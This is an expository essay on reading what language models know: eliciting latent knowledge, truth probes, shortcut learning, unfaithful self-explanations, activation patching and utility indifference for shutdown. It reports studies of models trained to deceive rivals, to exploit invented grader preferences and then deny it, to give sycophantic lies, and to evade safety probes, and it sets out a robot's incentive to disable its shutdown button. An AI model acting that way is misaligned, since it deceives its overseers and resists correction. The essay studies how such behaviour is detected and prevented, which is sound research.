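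A network finetuned for a new job will make wrong predictions whether its world model is missing or only hard to reach, so the difference may matter little to someone planning the finetuning, but it does affect the remedy. A network without the model needs different training data or a different design, as the orbit network did. The random-walk taxi network already had a good map, and strengthening one signal inside it prevented about two-thirds of its illegal rides.

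## Reading what a model knows from its internal activations

Researchers could check the maps inside Othello-GPT and the taxi networks because they already knew the board and the streets. A more capable system may hold information that nobody else has, and may leave it out of its answers. Alignment researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for any information that a system holds internally but may not report.

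### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the system takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge only the video.

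Under some plans, the video shows a diamond because the diamond is still there. Under others, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly when this happens, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, a reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

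The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond's location inside the predictor and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. People always reach the right conclusion in the training cases, so training on them can't favour either one. If a thief fools the camera completely, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

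Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator, and for each they looked for a bad reporter that it would fail to rule out. For example, a person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the video using knowledge an ordinary viewer lacks. A simulator could still match these labels by predicting what an extremely thorough viewer would conclude, and it would miss any trick that relied on physics unknown to humans. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and a translator only has to locate a few concepts. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the predictor can keep growing until translation is more complicated than simulation.

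*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's contest for further proposals, describes an idea that uses pairs of cases with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any hidden difference between the cases, even one unrelated to the diamond.

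Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if y is the value that the agent itself considers most likely, given its observations o:

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every alternative ŷ.

Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. The delivery robot with the false map is honest but not truthful when it reports that the bridge is unsafe.

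Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce an agent that predicts its graders' verdicts, even if the graders were right throughout training. This can happen whenever the graders would make mistakes under some other conditions and the method accepts any agent that performs optimally in training. If the graders make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will predict verdicts instead of answering honestly.

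The word "impossibility" in the title is too strong for this result. The theorem shows that methods that judge agents only by their behaviour can fail, but not how often they will. It doesn't apply to methods that examine the agents' activations.

### When the system has different concepts

A direct translator needs a concept inside the predictor that corresponds to the human one. Translation is easy if the predictor records what is at every point in space, because the reporter can find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. Othello-GPT was similar because a fixed rule converted "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

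Other systems could be much harder to translate. One predictor might represent only atoms, so "the diamond is in the room" would correspond to a long calculation over a huge number of them. Another might forecast social events from abstract laws that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which the system's internal quantities don't resemble any concept a person would recognise. They point out that large language models already contain some computations that people can interpret and many that they can't.

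One of the more ambitious proposals, that people adopt the predictor's own model and use it to label difficult cases, also fails when the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. If that model has no entry for "diamond", people could use it to predict the video perfectly and still not know where the diamond was. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

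### Training and testing a truth probe

Probes offer a more direct approach, in which researchers look for the model's view of a statement in its activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard recipe:

1. Collect statements that people have labelled as true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers.
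3. Find the weights w that best predict the labels from the formula

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where μ is the average of the recorded activations and σ converts any number into a probability. The language model stays the same throughout, and only w changes. Researchers call w a truth direction, because the probe scores a statement by how far its activations lie along w.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but in reverse order.

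A high score on new statements of the same kind does not show that a probe will work on questions that nobody can label, where it would be most useful. The ambiguity in the vault example also applies here. People label statements as true when they believe them, so a probe that reads the model's representation of human opinion could fit the training data as well as one that reads what the model knows.

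### Models that err for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers so that they could test whether probes would find the right ones. They finetuned each of eight base models separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the error was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

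Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They recognised that the training data left two possibilities open. With Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to read either. With Bob the two come apart, and only a probe that had learned to read the correct answer would continue to find it. The measure of success was

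gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts.

The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. It ran each question twice, once with each possible answer added, and gave the probe both sets of activations. In a harder test, the probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and judged the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method recovered 75 per cent of the gap in this test, with an AUROC of about 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Excluding two tasks where the gap was too small to measure well, the share recovered ranged from 40 per cent for science questions to 92 per cent for judging sentiment. Another method, which only checked whether activations differed from those on Alice's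 easy questions, flagged Bob's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

These experiments show that a correct answer can still be read from a model's activations when the model gives a different one. But this is an easy case, because Mallen and colleagues had taught every model to give the correct answers and to stop giving them when a keyword appeared. We can't tell from this result whether a probe would work on a model that had never given the correct answer.

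Probes seem to find much less hidden knowledge in models that nobody has trained to err. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the answers of two such models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate, but on two of three datasets there were few questions where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Most disagreements arose because either the probe or the model had low confidence. On the third dataset such contradictions were more common, but the probes also made more errors. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also gives a sceptical answer, "Mostly Not", in its full title.

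### What else a probe may be reading

The probes trained on Alice's prompts happened to follow the truth, but other probes trained in a similar way have not. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. After training with rewards, a version of Gemma-2-9B deceived the rival every time.

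A probe trained on the model's last-layer activations in conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the first probe could learn either. With a rival they are always opposites, so its score of 0.006 for the bit is equivalent to a score of 0.994 for the answer. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 might mistake it for evidence that the model had suppressed or inverted its representation of the truth.

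Testing only on conversations with allies could not have revealed this problem. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both had perfect accuracy on conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

Layer depth may explain why probes worked better on the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues found that probes generalised best from the middle layers. In several of Jayabahu's deceptive models, probes trained only on allies also recovered the secret bit perfectly at earlier layers but gave inverted readings at later ones, perhaps because the last layers mostly represent the answer the model is about to give. Training on both allies and rivals is a limited remedy, because it requires labelled examples of the deception one wants to detect. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the successful probes may have detected a copy of the prompt instead of anything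 the model had worked out.

Probes on very early layers make a different error. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones. This would happen if the probes detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the word "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both. Probes were less reliable when judging a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

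A probe can also succeed because the wording of a statement reveals the answer. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* with classifiers that used only short sequences of letters and words from each statement, not a language model's activations. These classifiers were 97 to 99 per cent accurate on two widely used datasets of number comparisons. High probe scores on those datasets are therefore weak evidence of what a model represents.

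However, wording did not explain how well probes transferred to new subjects. Garg trained a wording-only classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish translations. It was right 49 per cent of the time, while published probes had reached 97 per cent on the same transfer. With training on plain and negated statements about cities and testing on negated translations, the wording-only classifier scored 50 per cent and probes scored 96 to 99 per cent. This is good evidence that the probes detect something in the model beyond the statements' wording. That might still not be belief, since truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, a concern raised in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026).

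### General and narrow truth directions

Studies disagree about how far truth probes generalise. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

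The same probes barely detected sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, which made true statements count as lies, but a probe that only detects whether a statement is true ought to fail that test.

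A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one subject or one kind of lie. A probe trained on a single kind picks up a mixture of these directions and may miss the general one.

The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Before this training, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Afterwards, it was 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller.

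The general direction is less useful in practice than it sounds. Ying and colleagues found it by training on labelled examples of every kind, including the sycophantic lies, so it may fail on a kind of lie that nobody has collected yet. Pushing the model's activations along the general direction made its performance slightly worse, whereas pushing them along the specific directions made it more confident in correct answers. The general direction may therefore have little influence on what the model says.

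The switched answers may also not all have been lies. Disagreement from a user with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that the model's answer is wrong, and the model could change its belief for that reason. If it did, a truth probe that classified the new answer as true would be right about the model's belief.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026), Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues tried to train probes that transfer better. Their probes judge whether a model's own answer to a quiz question is correct. Correct answers often differ from wrong ones in length or phrasing, and an ordinary probe can learn these differences. Bhandari and colleagues therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to tell whether the added word was right. Each word followed half of the correct answers and half of the wrong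 ones. Neither the answer alone nor the added word alone could then predict the label, so the probe had to combine the word with something in the model that indicated whether the answer was correct.

The probes were small neural networks trained on the TriviaQA question set. The table gives their AUROC on two question sets that were not used in training.

| Model | HaluEval, ordinary labels | HaluEval, balanced labels | PopQA, ordinary labels | PopQA, balanced labels |
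|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The new probes did better in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes scored higher for two of the three models, which suggests they had learned cues specific to that dataset. The two methods also read activations at different tokens, so the balanced labels may not explain all of the improvement. Even the best probe scored only 0.74, which means it ranks a wrong answer above a correct one about a quarter of the time. All three models are also small.

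### Sincere error or concealment

All of these methods look for knowledge that a system has but doesn't report. Where the system is sincerely wrong, it has no correct answer to recover. Suppose engineers train a truth probe on the delivery robot with the false map, using statements they have checked, and apply it to "The bridge is safe." The robot will report that the statement is false, and even a perfect probe of its beliefs will return "false". The agreement is evidence that the robot is honest, but not evidence of whether the bridge is safe.

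There is some evidence that language models have errors of this kind. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers with no basis in what the model has learned from those based on a false association learned in training. Internally, producing the second kind closely resembles recalling a true fact. A probe might therefore detect that a model is guessing but not that it has confidently learned something false, which may partly explain the low scores in the table above. Probes for harmful intent have the same limit. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) compared two models that behaved almost identically. The probes caught the one trained simply to be hostile more than 95 per cent of the time, but almost never caught the one trained to regard its hostility as protective.

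A disagreement between the probe and the report doesn't prove that the robot is hiding the truth either. The robot might have a correct survey that its route planner never uses, or traffic counts from which the probe, but not the robot, has learned to infer that the bridge is sound. To tell a deceptive robot from a mistaken one, engineers would need several tests on which the two should behave differently.

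| Test | Robot that knows the bridge is sound and hides it | Robot that sincerely believes it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable probe of its beliefs | Contradicts the report | Agrees with the report |
| Different people ask, for different purposes | The report may change | The report stays the same |
| Predictions that depend on the bridge | Fit a sound bridge | Fit an unsafe one |
| The robot receives a trustworthy inspection | The report may change, but its predictions don't | Both change |
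| Training in candour about other subjects | It may start to report the truth | It still reports that the bridge is unsafe |

The quirky models and Jayabahu's deceptive models would fail the second test because their answers depended on a name or on who was asking, but a system that deceives everybody would pass it. The third test is close to the standard that Christiano and colleagues set for showing that a model knows its answer is wrong. The model must correctly predict the observable effects of an event while denying that the event happened. If the robot reports that the bridge is closed to traffic but correctly predicts how many lorries will arrive from the far side, it probably knows that the bridge is open. The fourth test can give the wrong result if a sincerely mistaken system ignores good evidence, as the optimistic agents in the security game did.

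Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) ran something like the last test in *Split Personality Training*. They studied a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit preferences they had invented for its grader, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights that switch on only after the model has answered and make it review its answer candidly. The reviews caught 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited an invented preference and cleared 95.3 per cent of the rest. Without the extra weights, the model never admitted to exploiting the preferences.

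Some of the exploitation was visible in the text, since an ordinary copy of Llama that had no information about the invented preferences detected 46.1 per cent of it. The written reviews are stronger evidence of latent knowledge because they often named the preference involved, such as favouring answers that mention the populations of countries in brackets. None of the examples used to train the extra weights contained these preferences, and an outsider would have had no reason to think of them, so the information almost certainly came from the model.

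The first test in the table requires a probe that responds to a model hiding the truth, not merely to its being wrong. *Rift* (2026) proposes a useful control. Besides an honest model and one that lies about things it knows, it includes a "naive liar", which is trained to give the same wrong answers but never learned the right ones. A signal that appears in the knowing liar but not in the naive one can't come from the wrong answers, because both models give them. The control works only if the naive liar doesn't know the right answers, which is hard to ensure for facts it may have learned in its original training.

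Even a carefully tested probe can miss a lie that leaves no trace in a system's activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a system that looks up its replies in a store of prepared answers. The look-up is the same for true and false replies, so a probe cannot tell them apart. To catch a false reply, someone has to know the right answer from another source. That is also the only way to discover that a robot is sincerely mistaken about its bridge.

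## Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even when somebody knows the right answer, a system can match it without having a true picture of why it is right. Physics has a famous example. Hydrogen emits light at certain wavelengths only, and in 1887 Albert Michelson found that one of its spectral lines is really two lines very close together. Arnold Sommerfeld explained the gap in 1916. He assumed that the electron travels around the nucleus in an ellipse, that only certain ellipses are possible, and that the electron gets heavier as it speeds up, as relativity requires. To a close approximation, this gave the energy levels

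E(n, k) ≈ −(E₁ / n²) · [1 + (α² / n²)(n/k − 3/4)],

where E₁ is 13.6 electronvolts, α is about 1/137, n sets the size of the ellipse and k its shape. For n = 2, the two possible shapes differ in energy by about one part in 75,000.

In 1928 Paul Dirac's quantum theory led to exactly the same formula as Sommerfeld's. Dirac's electron has no orbit, and k depends partly on its spin, an intrinsic angular momentum that Sommerfeld's theory lacked. Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle and Erwin Schrödinger called it an accident, as Suslov (2024) recounts in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*.

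The old theory did fail elsewhere. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, points out that the formula gives only the energy levels. An atom emits light when its electron drops to a lower level, and if every drop could happen, hydrogen would have lines that nobody sees. Between 1916 and 1926 physicists considered six versions of the theory, with different rules about which lines occur and how bright they are, and none fitted the data perfectly. The theory also couldn't explain ordinary helium, which has two electrons, or how some spectral lines split in a magnetic field. Physicists explained the splitting only after 1925, when they understood spin, according to *One hundred years ago Alfred Landé unriddled the Anomalous Zeeman Effect* (2022).

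Many physicists think that Sommerfeld made two errors that cancelled: he left out both the electron's spin and its wave nature. A short calculation supports them. Adding wave mechanics without spin replaces k with k − ½. For n = 2, the difference between the two values of n/k then rises from 1 to 8/3, which makes the predicted gap far too wide. Vickers argues instead that the old and new theories share the structure that produces Sommerfeld's formula, and shows that the missing ½ has no effect on the energies if relativity is ignored. But it does affect them once relativity is included, so cancellation seems to be at least part of the explanation.

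### From success to truth

Philosophers have long argued about whether a theory's predictive success is evidence that it is true. Scientific realists say it is, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if false theories predicted so well. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) describes a case where such a coincidence happened. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a classical gas and predicted the ratio between how well metals conduct heat and how well they conduct electricity. The theory's values for the electrons' heat capacity and speed each threw the prediction off by a factor of about 100, but in opposite directions, so the result was within a factor of two of the measured value. Correcting only one of these errors would have made the prediction about 100 times too high or too low.

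A realist can answer that one lucky theory doesn't refute a general pattern, just as one cheating student doesn't show that high marks are unrelated to understanding. Selection is another explanation of success. Scientists abandon theories that predict badly, so those that remain predict well whether or not they are true. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin objected that selection explains why scientists have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds.

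Selection is an especially good explanation for right answers from neural networks, because training adjusts millions of numbers until the errors on a set of examples are small. Low error on similar examples is therefore weak evidence of a true model. Success on a different kind of case is stronger evidence, but not conclusive. Sommerfeld's formula, which came from a wrong model of the atom, also worked for helium atoms that had lost one electron.

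### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people found no trickery. But Hans was right only when the questioner knew the answer. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes tests with blinders that showed the horse also needed to see the questioner.

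| Blinders | Questioner out of sight | Unclear | Questioner in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6% correct (35 tests) | 18% (11 tests) | 89% (56 tests) |
| Small | 24% correct (25 tests) | 72% (39 tests) | 82% (44 tests) |

Hans kept straining to see around the blinders, and with the small ones it was often unclear whether he could. Von Osten counted the unclear tests as ones in which Hans could not see. This gives a success rate of about 53 per cent with small blinders, which makes it look as if Hans could often answer correctly without visual signs.

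Pfungst discovered that Hans began to tap when questioners leaned forward slightly in expectation of an answer, and stopped when they unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right number. In 127 stopwatch measurements, the horse reacted an average of 0.45 seconds after the jerk. Questioners didn't have to ask the question aloud. Hans failed when they suppressed the movements, and they could get any number they liked by making them deliberately. Hans could answer correctly because he had an excellent model of people's head movements, and he didn't need a model of arithmetic.

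Machine-learning researchers call this kind of solution a shortcut. A system that takes a shortcut relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't relevant to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for this.

### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut in a classifier that also had to deal with horses. They compared it with a neural network on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both scored very well. To see why, they used a method that divides a classifier's output among the pixels of the image, so that the shares add up to the whole:

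Σₚ Rₚ = f(x),

where f(x) is the output for image x and Rₚ is the share due to pixel p. Plotted as a heatmap, the shares show which parts of the picture mattered.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared which parts of horse pictures two classifiers relied on. The neural network relied mainly on the horse and its rider. The other classifier often relied on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. After the researchers removed the tag, this classifier could no longer recognise the horse. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

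The neural network also used a shortcut. It needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and the network had learned to associate plain blue padding with aeroplanes. People had examined heatmaps for all 20 categories and missed this. The shortcut was found when software sorted the heatmaps into groups, and one group showed the network relying on the borders to identify aeroplanes. Looking at a few explanations one by one is therefore a poor way to rule out shortcuts.

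### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. They built a similar dataset, with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital and 408 positive ones collected from journal articles and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even in the lettering on the film, would perfectly separate the positive images from the negative ones.

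They also built a second dataset, from hospitals in one region of Spain, and tested networks trained on each dataset with images from the other. In the later version of the study (DeGrave 2024, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*), the networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the same sources as their training data. These fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset's hospitals. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost 47 and 60 per cent of their advantage over guessing.

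DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the fall in performance. Simpler networks did no better. In the Spanish dataset, patients counted as positive on the basis of laboratory tests, even if their lungs looked normal. But the fall remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

The researchers got more direct evidence by editing the images. X-rays carry a letter marking the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between sources. When the researchers swapped the letters between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far smaller effects. This was only one pair of images, but heatmaps for many others also highlighted the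 letters.

Testing at other hospitals exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, it can raise a network's score at a new hospital even if the network detects no disease. Some of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts too. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

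Medical systems intended for sale have had similar faults. In the 2024 work, DeGrave describes a skin cancer detector with European approval that responded partly to the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin. Other systems had learned to detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert after diagnosing it. Such a system could score well on hospital records but be useless for patients who have not yet been diagnosed. DeGrave's own audit found that the dermatology systems it examined relied partly on features that dermatologists use and partly on irrelevant ones, such as effects of how the photograph was taken.

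Language models can answer questions using common sense instead of the evidence, as the models in *Causal Tongue-Tie* did. When the two agree, nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used.

### A correct sum with a false explanation

A shortcut is at least something that researchers can look for in the input. A language model can also give a correct answer by a sound method and then describe a different method. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside their model Claude when it adds 36 and 59. They found two main pathways working in parallel:

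1. One pathway estimates the size of the answer. It combines rough values, such as "about 40 plus about 60", and arrives at about 92.
2. The other handles only the last digits. From 6 and 9 it determines that the answer must end in 5.

Together these give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the model in effect picks the one nearest to its estimate, any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to the right answer.

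When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it says that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This method is valid, but it isn't the one the model used. The model has seen many written explanations of addition but had to develop its own way of predicting the answers, so there is little reason to expect its explanation to match its method. The mismatch doesn't imply that the model is hiding anything, since it may have no access to its own pathways. The finding applies to a sum that the model does in one go and explains afterwards. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, the written digits become part of its input and it may actually use them.

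Other models have been found to use related methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it, much as one adds hours on a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a model that does several small clock sums at once. To add 6 and 8, it finds the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers. On a clock with five hours, for example, 6 becomes 1, 8 becomes 3, and the sum is 4. The clocks for 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so the answer could be 4, 14 or 24. To choose 14, the model also needs a clock with a longer period or a rough estimate of the sum's size, like the one Claude uses to get 95.

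Beckmann and Queloz see this parallel use of several different mechanisms as an important difference between language models and people. It also means that an account of a single procedure will probably leave something out.

### Correct answers from invalid steps

Claude's hidden method for small sums is reliable, but wrong steps can also lead to right answers. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Among fractions below one with two-digit numerators and denominators, crossing out the numerator's last digit and a matching first digit in the denominator also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, but for no others. A pupil who used this trick would get full marks on a test of these four fractions without understanding fractions at all.

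Ordinary tests are less extreme, but some bad reasoning can earn marks on them too. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test by sound reasoning, and reasons so badly about the rest that it does no better than chance. On average it will score 70 per cent, and one in seven of its correct answers will come from bad reasoning. Open-ended questions make lucky answers rarer, but a model can still answer them correctly by using a shortcut or making errors that cancel out.

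The household agents that Che and colleagues trained on mismatched observations show that the quality of an agent's written reasoning can differ greatly from the quality of its results. But the agents' success rates don't measure how many successful runs contained a bad argument. A grader would have to check the steps as well as the outcome to find out. In training, a reward for the final answer also strengthens whatever produced it, including invalid steps such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

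### When researchers name the wrong mechanism

Since a model's own account can be false, researchers often prefer to intervene on its activations. In activation patching, they run a network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes to match. If it does, they may conclude they have found where the network stores the relevant fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. The patch may work by switching on a "dormant parallel pathway" that the network doesn't normally use.

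A toy version of the delivery robot shows how. Suppose the robot drives more cautiously as the river rises, and three of its internal numbers are involved:

- a records the height of the river, but nothing reads it.
- b is a spare input to the driving controls and is always zero.
- c also records the height, and the driving controls read it.

The robot's level of caution is 2b + c. On Monday the river's height is 1, so the three numbers (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) and the caution level is 1. On Friday the height is 5, so the numbers are (5, 0, 5) and the level is 5. A researcher copies various parts of Friday's run into Monday's.

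| Copied from Friday | Monday's numbers afterwards | Level of caution |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that mixes a and b equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| a alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| b alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| c alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction that mixes a and c equally | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch in the first row works perfectly. Friday differs from Monday by 4 in a and by 0 in b, and patching along a direction that mixes the two equally turns this into a change of 2 in each. The information comes from a, which has no effect on driving, and reaches the controls through b, which carries no information in normal use. The researcher would conclude that the robot stores the river's height in a mixture of a and b, when it actually drives by c, which the patch didn't touch.

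Splitting the direction into its parts exposes the mistake. The controls can't read a, so the researcher removes it and patches only b, and the effect disappears. The direction fails this test because its effect depends on the unread part. The mixture of a and c in the last row also includes a, but it passes because c produces the effect, which survives when the researcher removes a. The researcher can also set parts to zero on an ordinary day. Setting a and b to zero leaves the robot's driving unchanged, while setting c to zero changes it. Another check is whether the patched values occur in normal use, where b never has the value of 2 that the patch gives it.

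Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching, but they want additional evidence that the network really uses the patched directions. The warning applies to some of the more striking interventions. Goodfire supports its account of addition by amplifying the clock-like patterns to many times their natural level, and the Golden Gate Bridge experiment also pushed a pattern far beyond its normal range. At such levels, a network may respond through pathways that are normally inactive. These experiments show that a pattern can control the output, but they are weaker evidence that it usually does. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a stricter standard, under which a pattern represents something only if the network's use of it explains the network's success at the task.

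### When the reason matters

For a single sum, it hardly matters how Claude reached 95, because anyone can check the answer. The reason matters when the cue and the cause can occur without each other. Chest drains and collapsed lungs go together in a hospital's records, but a patient in the waiting room can have a collapsed lung and no drain yet. Sometimes the cue is reliable throughout the task itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network had learned to score endlessly at a pinball video game by nudging the table, without using the flippers. That works in the video game, but a real pinball machine would tilt and end the game.

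The reason also matters when people apply the explanation to new cases. Someone who believed Claude's account of carrying digits might trust it to add two 30-digit numbers in one go, since carrying works at any length. But Claude actually combines a rough estimate with the last digit, and that method doesn't extend to long numbers. An engineer who wanted the robot to ignore the river might delete a and b because the patch worked, and the robot would still slow down. Developers run a similar risk if they rely on a model's stated reasons for thinking it is in a simulation.

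Physicists still use Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen, and the false orbits do no harm there. But the orbits misled the people who tried to extend them to ordinary helium.

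## False beliefs put into a system on purpose

The delivery robot's map is wrong by accident, but engineers sometimes have reason to give a system a false picture of the world on purpose. A robot that plans to make as many deliveries as possible has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would lose that reason if it planned as though the off switch did nothing. Researchers may also want a language model to believe a false claim so they can see what it would do if the claim were true. Engineers can either change how a system plans and leave its knowledge intact, or train it until it believes the falsehood.

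### A shutdown button that never works

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would try to seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed removing this incentive by changing the value the AI assigns to its own destruction, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the explosives go off.

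Let u(w) be the value of a possible world w to the AI, and let X be the event that sets off the explosives. Armstrong groups together all the worlds that share the same history up to X. In each group, U₁ is the average value of the worlds where X happens, and U₀ is the average value of those where it doesn't. The corrected value is

v(w) = u(w) − U₁ + U₀ if X happens, and v(w) = u(w) if it doesn't.

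Both kinds of world now have the same average value, U₀, so the AI gains nothing by making X more or less likely.

The same correction can also apply to a shutdown button. Suppose a day's deliveries are worth 100 to the robot, a shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the engineers will press the button. Disabling the button takes time worth 5, and repairing a fault in it takes time worth 1.

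| Choice | Value to an ordinary robot | Value to a corrected robot |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a working button alone | 80 | 100 |
| Disable a working button | 95 | 95 |
| Repair a failing button | 79.2 | 99 |
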